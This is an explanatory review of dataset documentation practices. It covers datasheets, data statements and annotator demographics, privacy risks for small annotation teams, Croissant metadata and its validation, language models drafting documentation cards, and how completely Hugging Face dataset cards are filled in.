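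The first document is a requirements specification, which covers who needs the data, for what purpose, and whether data is even the right solution. In the second, a design document, the team explains how it will meet the requirements and why no existing dataset would do. During the work, the team keeps a diary of its decisions and the reasons for them, since these are easy to forget. A testing report then records whether the finished dataset meets the requirements and whether a tester who deliberately looked for harm found any. The last document is a plan for correcting errors and keeping the data up to date. Hutchinson and colleagues argued that people shouldn't create a dataset if they can neither maintain it nor accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained.

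The datasheet has no procedure for checking its answers, and the testing report fills that gap. If the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild had required that at least 40% of the people be women, a test would have recorded a failure before release, and they would have had to find more pictures or justify going ahead. Instead, users waited seven years after release for the demographic figures that appear in the datasheet.

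This approach requires writing and reviewing five documents. Hutchinson and colleagues observed that careful work on datasets is often an unpaid burden added to a full workload, and thought organisations would have to make it part of people's jobs and reward it. That seems realistic for a company building a dataset it will rely on for years, but less so for graduate students with a deadline.

The table compares the datasheet with three of these alternatives.

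| | Datasheet (2021) | Nutrition Label (2018) | Data Card (2022) | Life-cycle documents (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Purpose, creators and funders | General description only | Motivation, intended applications and funding | Intended uses, set out before collection |
| Contents | Written answers on examples, gaps, errors and subgroups | Statistics and plots computed from the data | Features, statistics, typical and unusual examples | Requirements beforehand, test results afterwards |
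| Collection and labelling | Methods, validation, workers, pay and processing | Source and contact details | Collection, labelling, validation and labellers' instructions | Diary of decisions and reasons |
| Consent | Notice, consent and withdrawal | Possible later module | No theme of its own | Evidence, where the requirements call for it |
| Unsuitable or risky uses | Direct question | Not covered | Risks, limitations and trade-offs | Tests that look for harm |
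| Upkeep | Contact, corrections, retention and old versions | Version history | Versions, retention and deletion | Separate maintenance plan |

### Who decided what the labels mean?

Companies often pay other firms to collect and label their data. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied two such firms, one in Buenos Aires that employed young people from slums and one in Sofia that worked with refugees from the Middle East. They observed the work for several weeks and conducted 30 interviews with workers, managers and engineers, including some at companies that buy these services.

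In one project, a Western European company that made identification systems ordered photographs of faces from five groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The founder of the Bulgarian firm thought it very debatable whether these categories could classify the world's people, but the client had set them, managers passed them on, and the workers collected the pictures. A datasheet would have a place for the five groups and the number of people in each, but no question about who chose the categories, whether the workers agreed with them, or whether they could have objected.

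Miceli and colleagues argued that the datasheet's questions about who created the data and how they were paid don't do enough to expose this hierarchy, which affects the labels as well as the workers. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), an earlier study of data annotation, also contains evidence that power imbalances shape the labels. This matters to dataset users because high agreement between annotators who always defer to the client may show only that they followed the same instructions.

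Defenders of the existing forms usually argue that they must stay short enough for people to fill in, and the same interviews support this. An engineer at a US start-up said documentation was a low priority for the company. An analyst at the Argentine firm described short projects in which the client buys 80 hours of work and documentation takes up 20 of them, which she considered a waste of money. If people already skip questions, adding new ones could reduce the information that readers get.

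A shorter form would still leave two other obstacles. Clients often treated details of how they produced their data as confidential. And an intern auditing the Bulgarian firm thought it would document its work more openly if customers demanded it, but she had never heard of a customer doing so.

A datasheet could cover part of what Miceli and colleagues found missing by asking a few factual questions about who defined the categories, whether annotators could challenge them, and who settled disagreements. These would add little to a form with 50 questions. Gebru and colleagues' experience with their legal and ethical section suggests that teams would probably avoid a separate section on power, so it seems better to put these questions with the others about labelling.

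More detail about workers doesn't necessarily help them, though. The Argentine firm already recorded who was responsible for each mistake, even after fixing it, and used its project records to measure performance. In a follow-up, *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) used 33 interviews and five design workshops to ask workers and managers at the two firms what they needed from documentation. Participants prioritised information about tasks, teams and payment, and a way to send feedback to the client. A datasheet that accompanies the finished dataset comes too late for that. Workers would need a document that they and the client could both read and amend during labelling. Its record of questions and changes would also give the dataset's creators a reliable source for the datasheet.

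## Can creators find out and publish who is in the data?

Creators can usually describe the people they recruit, because they can ask those people about themselves, but they can seldom describe the people who wrote text on the internet. Even when creators have this information, they must decide how much to publish, since a detailed description of a small team may identify its members.

### Why the forms ask about two groups

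Data statements have separate demographic fields for speakers and annotators because speakers produce the language a system learns from and annotators choose the labels it learns to predict. One group can be diverse when the other is not, as when four students at one university label comments by thousands of people.

The case for describing speakers is strong, because developers need to know more than which language was spoken. Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) described a large collection of Indian speech in *VAANI* and trained a separate Hindi speech recogniser on recordings from each of nine states. The recognisers tended to do better on Hindi from nearby states than from distant ones. This result concerns region rather than age or class.

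The case for describing annotators depends on whether people from different backgrounds really label the same text differently.

### Labels from a cross-section of Americans

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested this with POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. They recruited the annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by sex, age and race. Each annotator did one of four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments were, rating how polite emails were, rewriting emails to be more polite, or answering questions about a passage by highlighting part of it.

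For three of the tasks, Pei and Jurgens estimated how much each characteristic changed the result when people judged the same item. The table gives some of their estimates. Reading accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, measures how closely the highlighted words matched a reference answer.

| Comparison | Offensiveness (1–5) | Politeness (1–5) | Reading accuracy (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | No significant difference | Women 0.04 lower | Women 0.03 lower |
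| Black and Asian participants | Black participants 0.18 higher | Black participants 0.19 higher | Black participants 0.09 lower |
| White and Asian participants | White participants 0.10 lower | White participants 0.06 higher | White participants 0.06 lower |
| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | Older group 0.31 higher | Older group 0.25 higher | No significant difference |
| Graduate degree and high school | No significant difference | Graduates 0.14 lower | Graduates 0.06 higher |

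The researchers were surprised to find no gender difference in offensiveness ratings, because some earlier studies had found one. They had expected opinions to vary more than reading accuracy, but accuracy varied too, which they linked to unequal education in the US. However, when they checked 50 imperfect answers by hand, they found 8 in which the participant was correct and the reference answer was wrong.

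The differences between groups may be real, but they are probably less certain than the study's estimates imply. The statistical model accounted for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. Each person rated 50 comments, and the model treated those ratings as if they had come from separate people. A few unusually strict raters in a small group could therefore make the whole group appear to differ from the others.

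The second reason concerns a comparison with the original labels for the Reddit comments. Average ratings by White participants had a correlation of 0.66 with the original scores, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. The dataset's creators had not described their annotators, so Pei and Jurgens inferred from these correlations that the annotators were more likely to have been White. But in a sample that matches the US population, a typical comment would have several White raters and perhaps one Black or Asian rater. An average of several ratings is less erratic than a single rating, so it would correlate better with almost any sensible score.

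### Group averages and individual people

The gap between Black and White participants' offensiveness ratings was about 0.29 points. Annotators could only choose whole numbers, so two people who disagreed were at least one point apart. A gap of 0.29 could arise if 29 in every 100 Black participants rated a comment one point higher than White participants did, and the other 71 gave the same ratings as White participants. Race would then be a poor predictor of a person's rating.

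Other researchers have tested how well annotators' demographics predict their labels. For *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues built software to predict how individual annotators would label toxic comments. Adding demographic information about the annotators didn't significantly improve the predictions. For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), a team that included Orlikowski, Pei and Jurgens trained language models to predict individuals' ratings in five tasks. Training improved the predictions, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular annotators rather than patterns shared by demographic groups.

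These results are compatible with the POPQUORN study's because they measured different things. Pei and Jurgens compared the average ratings of groups, and a large enough sample can reveal even a slight difference between averages. The later studies tested whether knowing a person's group helps predict their label, and a slight difference between groups does little to improve such predictions. The 2023 software also learned from each annotator's other labels, which would already reflect much of any effect of their background.

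Annotators' opinions of the people they are judging may be more informative than their demographics. In *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to judge whether witnesses at US congressional hearings had answered politicians' questions, and whether they were being sincere. The crowdworkers disagreed about 53.5% of the answers. They were also asked how they felt about each witness, and giving a model this information raised its score for predicting the full set of labels from about 56 to 62 out of 100. Even so, crowdworkers who disliked a witness often still accepted an answer as honest.

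Demographic fields are still useful for choosing a dataset, because the person choosing rarely needs to predict one annotator's labels. Having many annotators partly cancels out their individual quirks, but not a tendency they all share. If every annotator comes from a group that rates insults as slightly milder than others do, hiring more people from that group won't correct the labels. A user can spot this possibility from the fields, but would need to collect some labels from other people to find out whether it matters for the task.

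### Empty fields and full ones

What creators write in these fields depends largely on where their data came from. *DAN+* (Plank, Jensen and van der Goot, 2021) presents a collection of Danish texts for training software to recognise names and standardise spelling. The texts are news, tweets, Reddit posts and pages from Arto, a defunct Danish social network. The data statement describes the social media speakers as Danish and Scandinavian users of those sites, and lists their gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status as "unknown". It also lists the news writers' demographics as unknown. For the four annotators, it gives an age range of 25 to 40, along with gender, ethnicity, native languages and occupation.

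The missing information matters because the sources differ. The annotators corrected about 16% of the words in the Arto sample but about 3% in the Twitter sample. Arto's users may have been younger, or people may have written differently online in those years, and a reader can't tell which from the statement. A developer building software for today's teenagers wouldn't know whether the Arto text was a good substitute for their writing.

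Ferracane and colleagues wrote "No information was collected" for the ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic status of the speakers at the hearings. They noted that both sexes were present and presumed that everyone was over 30. But 91 of the 111 speakers were members of Congress, whose ages and careers are public record. The creators could have looked up many of these facts without intruding on anyone's privacy.

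They gave the same answer for the age, gender, ethnicity and first language of their crowdworkers, whom they could have asked. They fully described only the person who wrote the annotation guidelines, a 40-year-old Hispanic woman studying for a doctorate. Even a complete breakdown of the 68 crowdworkers might have misled readers, because four of them labeled half of the data. When a few people do much of the work, it is better to report both the number of people in each group and the share of labels they provided.

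Dataset creators may lack detailed demographics even for speakers they hire. Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023) paid people to act out or write customer service conversations for *NATCS*. They had no detailed demographics for these speakers, but wrote that they had "male and female speakers from a variety of age ranges". A reader can't tell from this whether the ages ran from 20 to 35 or from 20 to 80. They described the annotators in the same words, but added that all of them had formal training in linguistics, which is more useful for judging the labels.

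Pulikodan and colleagues also hired through outside companies, but they required the companies to collect each speaker's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status, languages and places of residence. Software flagged missing or impossible answers, such as a length of residence greater than the speaker's age. The creators could therefore publish figures for all 158,441 speakers, who came from 165 Indian districts and were recorded describing pictures in 105 languages.

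The plan was to spread speakers evenly between the ages of 20 and 70, with about 20% in each decade, but 61% were in their twenties and fewer than 4% in their sixties. Women made up 53% of the speakers and men 47%. About 38% had left school after 12th grade, and 34% were graduates. A company building a telephone service for pensioners would know from these numbers to test it on older people first.

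It couldn't easily use this dataset for the test, though. The published details for each recording include the speaker's gender, postcode, languages and past places of residence, but not age, education or socioeconomic status. Developers can see that older speakers are scarce, but can't pick out their recordings to check whether a recogniser makes more mistakes on them.

### Why web text is harder to describe

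Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) could directly describe only some of the writers in their German hate speech dataset. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, they gathered about 11,000 sentences that might fool a hate speech detector. Their annotators wrote or rewrote about a third of these, so they could describe those writers. Most of the rest came from two existing collections. For sentences machine-translated from an English dataset, they referred readers to that dataset's own statement. For newspaper sentences, they could only assume that most of the writers were German journalists, and they noticed that some sentences looked more like readers' comments.

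Creators who recruit people can ask them about themselves, explain why, and get permission to publish the answers. Many people are willing to answer. More than 95% of the participants who rated Reddit comments for Pei and Jurgens completed the demographic questionnaire, although they could choose not to disclose any item. Prolific had already supplied some of this information, but Pei and Jurgens asked again so that participants could describe themselves and agree to share their answers.

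People who collect posts from a website usually get the text and perhaps a username. Contacting thousands of account holders is rarely practical, and those who replied might not resemble those who didn't. General statistics about the site's users aren't a reliable substitute, because a search for particular topics or words won't return a random sample of those users. It is better to mark the demographic field "unknown" and describe how the search worked, which at least helps readers judge who might be missing.

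### Describing a small team

Annotators are easier to question than the people who wrote web text, but there are often so few of them that a description can reveal who they are. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (Kumar, Nandi and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 15,000 social media comments in Meitei, Bangla, Hindi and English, labelled for aggression and for bias over gender, religion, caste and ethnicity. The researchers couldn't identify the commenters' demographics beyond their language, but they profiled eight annotators individually, giving each person's exact age, gender, religion, city, qualifications and languages. Six of the profiles also include political leanings.

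Seven of the eight annotators were Hindu and one was Muslim. Four were centrist, two were leftist and none was described as right-wing. Many of the comments were about Muslims or about the Hindu nationalist party that governs India, so a user might want people with other views to check a sample of the labels.

But the statement also names the dataset's curators and their employers, so colleagues or a stranger with a search engine could probably match several of the profiles to names. That is a serious risk for people who have publicly judged which comments about religion and caste are hateful.

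Goldzycher and colleagues revealed less about their first seven annotators. They reported gender, education, native language and age separately, with ages in ten-year ranges, so readers can learn that one annotator was in their thirties but not that person's gender. This is safer than publishing complete profiles, and users can still see that the team was young and highly educated.

The creators also gave percentages, but these don't hide anyone in a team of seven, where 14% is one person. The statement shows that one of the seven was non-binary, and since all were recruited at the same university, people there might know who it was. The creators could have asked that annotator whether to publish the detail, or combined some categories.

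Describing annotators as a group doesn't protect someone who is the group's only member. Kumar and colleagues listed only one annotator for Meitei, so any description of "the Meitei annotators" would describe that person. Describing all eight annotators together would protect them better, but readers would no longer know who had annotated the data in each language. Creators in this position could publish only the facts that most affect the labels, such as fluency in the language, and share the rest with researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

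Large datasets can carry a similar risk if they include details about each person. The Indian speech collection has no names, but someone who knew a speaker might recognise their voice, especially with a postcode and a list of places they had lived. Leaving out age makes speakers a little harder to identify. Totals for the whole dataset are much safer and still show which groups are scarce.

### Categories that don't travel

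Ethnic categories that make sense in one country may mean little in another. Pei and Jurgens used categories from the US census, which suited a study of Americans. In India, the same list would put nearly everyone under "Asian" and miss the differences of caste, religion and region that Kumar and colleagues needed to describe. The form that Ferracane and colleagues used asks for "locally appropriate categories", which is sensible for people who know the country.

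Local categories are harder to compare, however. The Indian speech collection records education as "10th pass" or "12th pass", which a foreign reader has to look up, and socioeconomic status on a scale designed for India. That scale also changed between the specification, which has five levels and none called simply "Middle", and the published results, which have six levels and put 20.5% of speakers in "Middle". Creators can prevent this confusion by publishing the question they asked and the choices they offered.

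Another solution is to let people describe themselves in their own words, as Pei and Jurgens did for participants whose identities weren't on the list. This describes each person more accurately but produces answers that few others share. In their analysis of offensiveness, Pei and Jurgens excluded 16 annotators whose categories were too rare. That was reasonable for estimating averages, but it may leave out the people whom standard categories fit worst. A data statement doesn't need statistical tests, so it can include rare answers wherever that is safe.

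### Guessing from names, faces and voices

Creators who can't ask the people in their data for demographic details may be tempted to guess them. The demographic figures for Labeled Faces in the Wild came from crowdworkers looking at photographs, and the curators of the hate speech tweets estimated age and ethnicity partly from what people had written. Guessing from names is no more reliable, since people of different genders and ethnicities share names, and names can change with marriage or migration.

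Checking may involve guesswork even when speakers have described themselves. Pulikodan and colleagues asked checkers to listen to recordings and decide whether each speaker was a man, a woman or a child. Checkers who couldn't decide between a man and a woman were told to go with their first impression. This check can catch a recording made by the wrong person, but it may also cast doubt on a truthful speaker whose voice doesn't match the checker's expectations.

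Guesses may be accurate enough to reveal a large imbalance, such as the shortage of women in Labeled Faces in the Wild. They are much less reliable for small groups, because wrongly adding even a small share of a large group can greatly inflate the count. If 20 of 1,000 people belong to a minority and the guesser wrongly adds 2% of the other 980, or about 20 people, the minority would appear about twice its true size. Creators who guess should say so, explain how, and publish only totals.

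### Consent and the law

Universities generally require an ethics committee to review research that recruits people and asks about sensitive subjects. The review is a good time to decide what the creators will publish, because someone who agrees to tell a researcher their religion hasn't necessarily agreed to have it published. Practice varies. Kumar and colleagues named their funder, Facebook Research, in the disclosures and ethical review section of their data statement, but didn't mention a review.

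Data protection law can also limit what creators collect. The GDPR gives special protection to information about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, so an organisation needs a specific justification to use it, such as the person's explicit consent. The same protection may apply when an organisation infers a named person's ethnicity or religion. Age, gender and native language don't get this special protection, but they are still personal data when they relate to someone identifiable.

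The GDPR does not cover information that is truly anonymous. Creators who recruit a large group can therefore ask for consent, publish totals and delete the individual answers once they no longer need them. This is harder with a team of seven, whose totals may still identify someone. Protecting privacy can also conflict with examining data for bias, which some laws now require, because bias is easier to examine with the details that privacy law protects.

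### How often creators report these details

Few studies have counted how often datasets report demographics, and the clearest count is several years old. Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets of offensive language in 2020. According to Pei and Jurgens, only 12 of them (19%) came with detailed information about the annotators. That is low for a subject where annotators' opinions matter so much, but the review covers only one kind of data and can't show whether reporting has improved since.

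In 2026, Pulikodan and colleagues listed 20 other collections of Indian speech, and for five of them the creators hadn't reported the number of speakers. Privacy can't explain that omission, because a speaker count doesn't identify anyone.

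## Can documentation be read, checked or written by software?

Gebru and colleagues advised against automating datasheets because they wanted the writing to make creators think about their data. Many practitioners still want automation because people often leave manual forms unfinished or let them go out of date. The number of datasets is another reason, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argued in *MetaGAI* that writing documentation by hand can't keep up with platforms such as Hugging Face, which host more than two million models and datasets.

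How well software can read, check or write documentation depends on whether the information it needs is in the data files, in a paper about the dataset, or only in the creators' memory.

### A format for software to read

In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) objected that existing dataset documentation is mostly prose with no standard structure, which search engines and machine-learning tools can't easily use. Machine-readable metadata puts the information in fixed fields instead. The main format for machine-learning datasets is Croissant, from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines the current version, 1.1.

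A Croissant record is a text file that accompanies the data. It gives general facts such as the dataset's name, licence and creators. It also lists the data files and describes how they fit together, for example which column contains the labels, and it can mark which examples are for training and which for testing. A program can then load the dataset without custom code. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), a separate vocabulary for responsible AI, adds 20 fields on matters such as collection, labelling, biases and limitations. Its designers drew on Hugging Face's dataset cards, Google's Data Cards and the Nutrition Label, so it overlaps a good deal with the datasheet.

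The table shows part of a record for an invented dataset of complaints to a city council, each labelled urgent or not urgent. The checksum is a string of characters that software computes from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Invented entry | Matching datasheet question | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | What licence applies? | An entry exists |
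| File | complaints.csv, with its checksum | How will users get the data? | The file downloads and hasn't changed |
| Columns | "text" (words) and "urgent" (true or false) | What does each example contain? | The columns exist and hold these types of data |
| Collection dates | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | When did collection take place? | The dates are valid |
| Annotator demographics | "Two council employees, aged 30 to 50" | None, but the data statement has a field for it | Some text is present |
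| Limitations | "No complaints made by telephone" | Which uses are unsuitable? | Some text is present |

The responsible-AI vocabulary has no separate field for consent, ethics review or annotators' pay. When Jain and colleagues wrote a sample record for a set of chatbot conversations, they mentioned the annotators' consent forms under annotator demographics, a field whose name doesn't tell a program that it contains consent information. The vocabulary also has no defined field for the demographics of people in the data, such as speakers. MLCommons mentioned one in the specification's discussion of inclusion but left it out of the list of fields.

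Version 1.1 of Croissant can record who or what produced each file, column or individual label. In one of the specification's examples, every label comes with its annotator's ID, gender and age. A user could calculate the share of labels provided by each gender or age group, but in a small team these details might identify someone.

Creators can also tag a dataset with the uses they permit, such as "Non-Commercial Use", so that software can check a planned use against the tag.

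MLCommons (2026) reported that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata and that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all supported the format. That total is large for a format launched in 2024, but it mainly measures adoption by platforms. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that requires Croissant records for new datasets, says these platforms generate only the core fields, so creators have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves.

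### Valid records with wrong answers

The NeurIPS validator checks that the file is in the right format, that it follows Croissant's rules, that the required responsible-AI fields are present, and that the data will load. These checks catch problems such as a broken link or a missing column.

Automated checks can't show that an answer is true or useful. The council's record would still be valid if it had "None" under limitations. Of the 20 responsible-AI fields, 19 accept free text, even the one for the number of labels per item, and the other takes dates.

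Two of the designers' own sample records show the kind of error that an automated check can miss. One describes satellite images of land burned by wildfires. The field for the type of collection has recommended values, such as "Direct measurement" and "Web Scraping", but the entry gives the number and size of the images. The other, by Jain and colleagues, describes ROOTS, a huge collection of text in many languages. Its entry on biases is about safety ratings for conversations, and seems to belong to the chatbot dataset. Both entries are well formed, so a person would have to read them to notice that anything was wrong.

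Software is much more reliable when the answer is in the files. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates Croissant records on the user's own computer, which matters for hospitals and others that can't upload their data. The program uses fixed rules for each file format rather than a language model. On 55 drug-research datasets whose creators had already written Croissant records, it recovered all 819 column names and agreed with the creators on 97.4% of the data types. It took at most 33 seconds on the datasets the team timed, compared with an estimated 15 to 30 minutes by hand.

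Al Attrach and colleagues chose not to rely on a language model alone because its output may vary from run to run, a hospital's database won't fit in its input, and it can't read some medical file formats without other tools. Their program takes every value either from the files or from something a person typed, so an auditor can trace each one. For the same reason, it fills in the responsible-AI fields only by copying what the user supplies.

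### Extracting answers from papers

Many of the other answers are in papers, which language models can read. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) tested two early models on 12 papers from journals that publish dataset descriptions. The researchers described each dataset by hand, then checked the models' answers against their own. GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time and Flan-UL2 69%, but the results varied greatly by field.

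| Information | GPT-3.5 correct | Flan-UL2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 100% | 100% |
| Annotation team | 100% | 91% |
| Biases | 83% | 75% |
| Place and time of collection | 42% | 42% |
| How the labels were validated | 42% | 33% |
| Licence | 8% | 25% |

With only 12 papers, one answer changes a score by about eight points, so the errors are more informative than the exact figures. The models often gave the paper's licence instead of the dataset's, or gave the authors' university as the place of collection and the publication date as the time of collection. Nearly all the invented answers that the researchers examined used real information from the paper in the wrong place. Such mistakes are hard to spot because they look plausible and the words appear in the source.

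A correct answer could also be that the paper didn't contain the information. That is useful to know, but a model could score 100% on a field without giving users any information about the dataset.

*MOLE* (Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem, 2025) gave seven newer models the harder task of extracting about 30 facts from each of 46 papers on datasets in Arabic, English and other languages. Average scores ranged from 60% for Gemma 3 to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correct answers included facts that weren't in the papers, such as a licence given only on the dataset's web page, so these scores don't mean that the newer models were worse than GPT-3.5. All the models improved when they could read that page too. Links, licences and repositories were still the hardest group, with a best score of 58%, against 74% for facts about the dataset's content.

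Licences were a weak point in both studies. A wrongly recorded licence can lead a company to use data illegally, yet the licence is one of the easiest facts for a dataset's creator to supply.

### Drafting whole cards

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They had ten models each write documentation cards from the text of 2,541 papers, one card per paper, with each paper presenting a dataset or an AI model. For datasets, the best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in 70% of the fields that had entries on the reference cards, and the others filled in between 28% and 56%. Across both kinds of card, the models usually covered technical details but filled in fewer than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance.

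The best model's main fault was omitting information, and it rarely invented any. To test whether the papers lacked the missing information, Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the project's code repository and Hugging Face page. The quality of its cards barely changed, so they concluded that the model was failing to extract facts scattered through long documents.

An important weakness of these scores is that language models also wrote the reference cards. Three small models drafted each card and a larger one edited the drafts. Two people checked a sample of 100 edited cards and rated them about 4.1 out of 5 on average, so the references were decent, but a fact that all the models missed would not lower any model's score. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had an extra advantage because Zhang and colleagues had also used it to select the evidence for the reference cards.

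*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports a smaller test on model cards, which describe AI models but include sections on their data. A jury of language models found at least one incorrect section in 22 of the 48 generated cards. The jury checked each card against only the files that the card cited, so it could have missed a contradiction elsewhere in the repository.

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested were small or inexpensive. Much stronger models are now available, and they would probably miss less and confuse fewer licences. But even these models can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as why a curator chose certain search terms or whether annotators felt able to question their instructions.

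Zhang and colleagues recommended treating generated cards as drafts for people to review. A dataset's creators can review them well because they know how it was made. An outsider can only compare the draft with the papers the model used.

### Scoring datasets automatically

Some researchers want software to judge datasets as well as describe them. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that datasheets make a dataset more transparent but don't measure its quality. The questions are open-ended and come with no criteria for a good answer, so conference reviewers can't easily compare datasets. The paper also argues that datasheets pay too little attention to data generated by language models. Part of its criticism rests on an old version of the form, since its summary includes the separate legal and ethical section that Gebru and colleagues had broken up, and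 omits the section on uses.

Their alternative, DataRubrics, covers ten aspects of a dataset:

- the sources of the data
- the annotators
- how new the data is
- how well the paper explains its creation
- its use in machine learning
- the annotation guidelines
- quality checks
- coverage of human languages
- coverage of other notations, such as those for molecules
- whether the code is public

A language model reads the paper and chooses one or more labels for each aspect, with a justification and a pointer to the relevant passage. The labels can show, for instance, that people wrote some of the examples and software generated the rest. They are not combined into an overall score.

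To compare this with human judgement, Winata and colleagues had experts apply the same rubrics to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, with a second expert checking each one. They then re-examined 100 of the experts' annotations using GPT-4.1-mini's output and found that 26% were wrong. The experts had often overlooked details, and many of their errors were about whether people or models had annotated the data. The model made similar mistakes.

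The 26% is the experts' error rate, not the rate at which the model disagreed with them. It supports using a model as a second reader, but doesn't show that the model is more accurate than a person. The re-examination could also have missed errors that both the experts and the model made.

DataRubrics also depends on the paper's description, so a team that wrote excellent guidelines and then labelled carelessly could still score well. Winata and colleagues found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers were about equally likely to have guidelines for collecting their data. They took this as a sign that the conference's policy worked even on rejected papers. It could also mean that having guidelines is a weak indicator of a dataset's quality.

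A simpler scheme can give a high score to a dataset with a serious fault. *AI Data Development* (Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris, 2025) presents a scorecard based on a form that dataset owners fill in. Each answer earns between −1 and 1, and the average for each topic determines its colour, with green for anything above 0.79. Informed consent is one of the 11 criteria for collection. A dataset with full marks on the other ten and −1 for consent would average 0.82 and be rated green for collection, even though nobody had agreed to take part.

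### Which aim does automation serve?

Automation mainly helps to inform users, who can search hundreds of thousands of records, load a dataset easily and check whether a file has changed since its creators described it. Software is also better than people at recording tedious facts such as column types, and few creators would learn much from typing those in.

Having a model draft the documentation does less to help creators reflect on their dataset, and may even hinder them. Creators who have to explain their dataset's limitations must think about who is missing from it. If a model has already written a sensible paragraph, they only have to decide whether it looks right. The Google teams that copied finished cards took a similar shortcut.

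In its responsible-AI specification, MLCommons calls for automating the record of a dataset's history as much as possible, and also suggests that documentation can encourage creators to reflect. Both are possible if software fills in what it can read from the files and leaves the rest to people. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* works roughly this way. It flags missing fields and prompts authors to describe the conditions in which they expect their dataset to fail. But authors who first see that prompt when they submit a paper have already collected their data.

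Teams could use language models to raise such questions earlier. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that their method was good at detecting when a paper lacked information. A team could run a similar check on its plan for a dataset, using the model to list what was missing but not to supply the answers.

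## How completely are datasets documented?

When documentation is voluntary, most dataset creators write little or nothing. Creators of popular datasets write much more, so documentation looks less complete when all datasets count equally than when they are weighted by downloads. Completeness is the share of expected items that a dataset's documentation includes, whether or not the information is correct.

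### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a dataset card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty. That left 7,433 datasets, or 30.9%, with a non-empty card. These datasets received 95.0% of all downloads.

Hugging Face's dataset card template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information such as the licence. Yang and colleagues used software to search each card for these titles and check that some text followed. All five sections had text in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The test is rough, because one vague sentence was enough for a section to pass, and a card that covered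 the same subjects under other headings would fail.

Even the 100 most popular cards were uneven. Description took up 36.2% of their text and structure 33.6%, while the section on considerations, which covers social impact, bias and limitations, took up 2.1%. Yang and colleagues seem to have mistaken this share of the words for a share of the cards, since they wrote in their discussion that about 2% of cards contain the section. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that even among cards for undownloaded datasets, 7.9% had all five sections.

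Creators who wrote about considerations averaged about 98 words, which is enough to warn users of a serious problem. The subject may be difficult, since users in an internal Hugging Face study found limitations the hardest part to write.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier study based on reading the cards rather than searching for titles. It covered every card on the site on 4 July 2022, when 1,925 of 6,758 datasets (28.5%) had a non-empty card. The share therefore hardly changed over the next eight months, while the number of datasets more than tripled.

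Two of the researchers then coded a random sample of 321 cards. About two thirds of the entries under description and structure had some content, compared with 17% under creation and 9% under considerations. Of the cards, 12% described the annotators, 18% identified who had produced the source data, and 41% gave licensing information.

The two studies seem to disagree about how often creators fill in the template's subsections, probably because they divided by different totals. Yang and colleagues reported that creators filled in 14 of 17 subsections more than half the time, whereas Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found 10 of 19 empty in at least 57% of cards. For the considerations section, at least, Yang and colleagues counted only the cards that included it, which leaves out creators who skipped it.

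Yang and colleagues asked five people to rate 150 dataset cards. The cards averaged 2.92 out of five for describing the dataset, 1.21 for explaining how its creators processed the data and 1.14 for guidance on using it. The raters preferred fuller cards, but they didn't try to use the datasets, so their scores don't show which cards would help someone who did.

Hugging Face has grown much larger since then. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, counted 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025 and obtained metadata for 554,300 of them. Only 10.2% had a tag for language and 12.9% a tag for their intended task. These figures aren't comparable with the 30.9%, because a creator can write a full card without adding tags, and a collection of photographs may not need a language tag. Still, most datasets lacked these tags even though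 choosing one takes a few seconds.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in a collection of data cards, which cover technical details more fully than privacy, legal matters and limitations.

### Do cards attract downloads?

Just 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so the 95.0% figure mostly reflects a few dozen well-known datasets. Because these may have been popular before anyone wrote their cards, the figure does not show that writing a card makes people use a dataset.

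Popularity can lead to documentation, because when many people use a dataset, their questions give somebody a reason to write down the answers. Hugging Face's template has a line for thanking the person who added the dataset to the site, which suggests that volunteers sometimes documented well-known datasets made by others. Funding could also explain both popularity and documentation, since a well-funded team can afford to make a good dataset and describe it properly. Someone who uploads a file for their own use has little reason to write a card and doesn't expect downloads.

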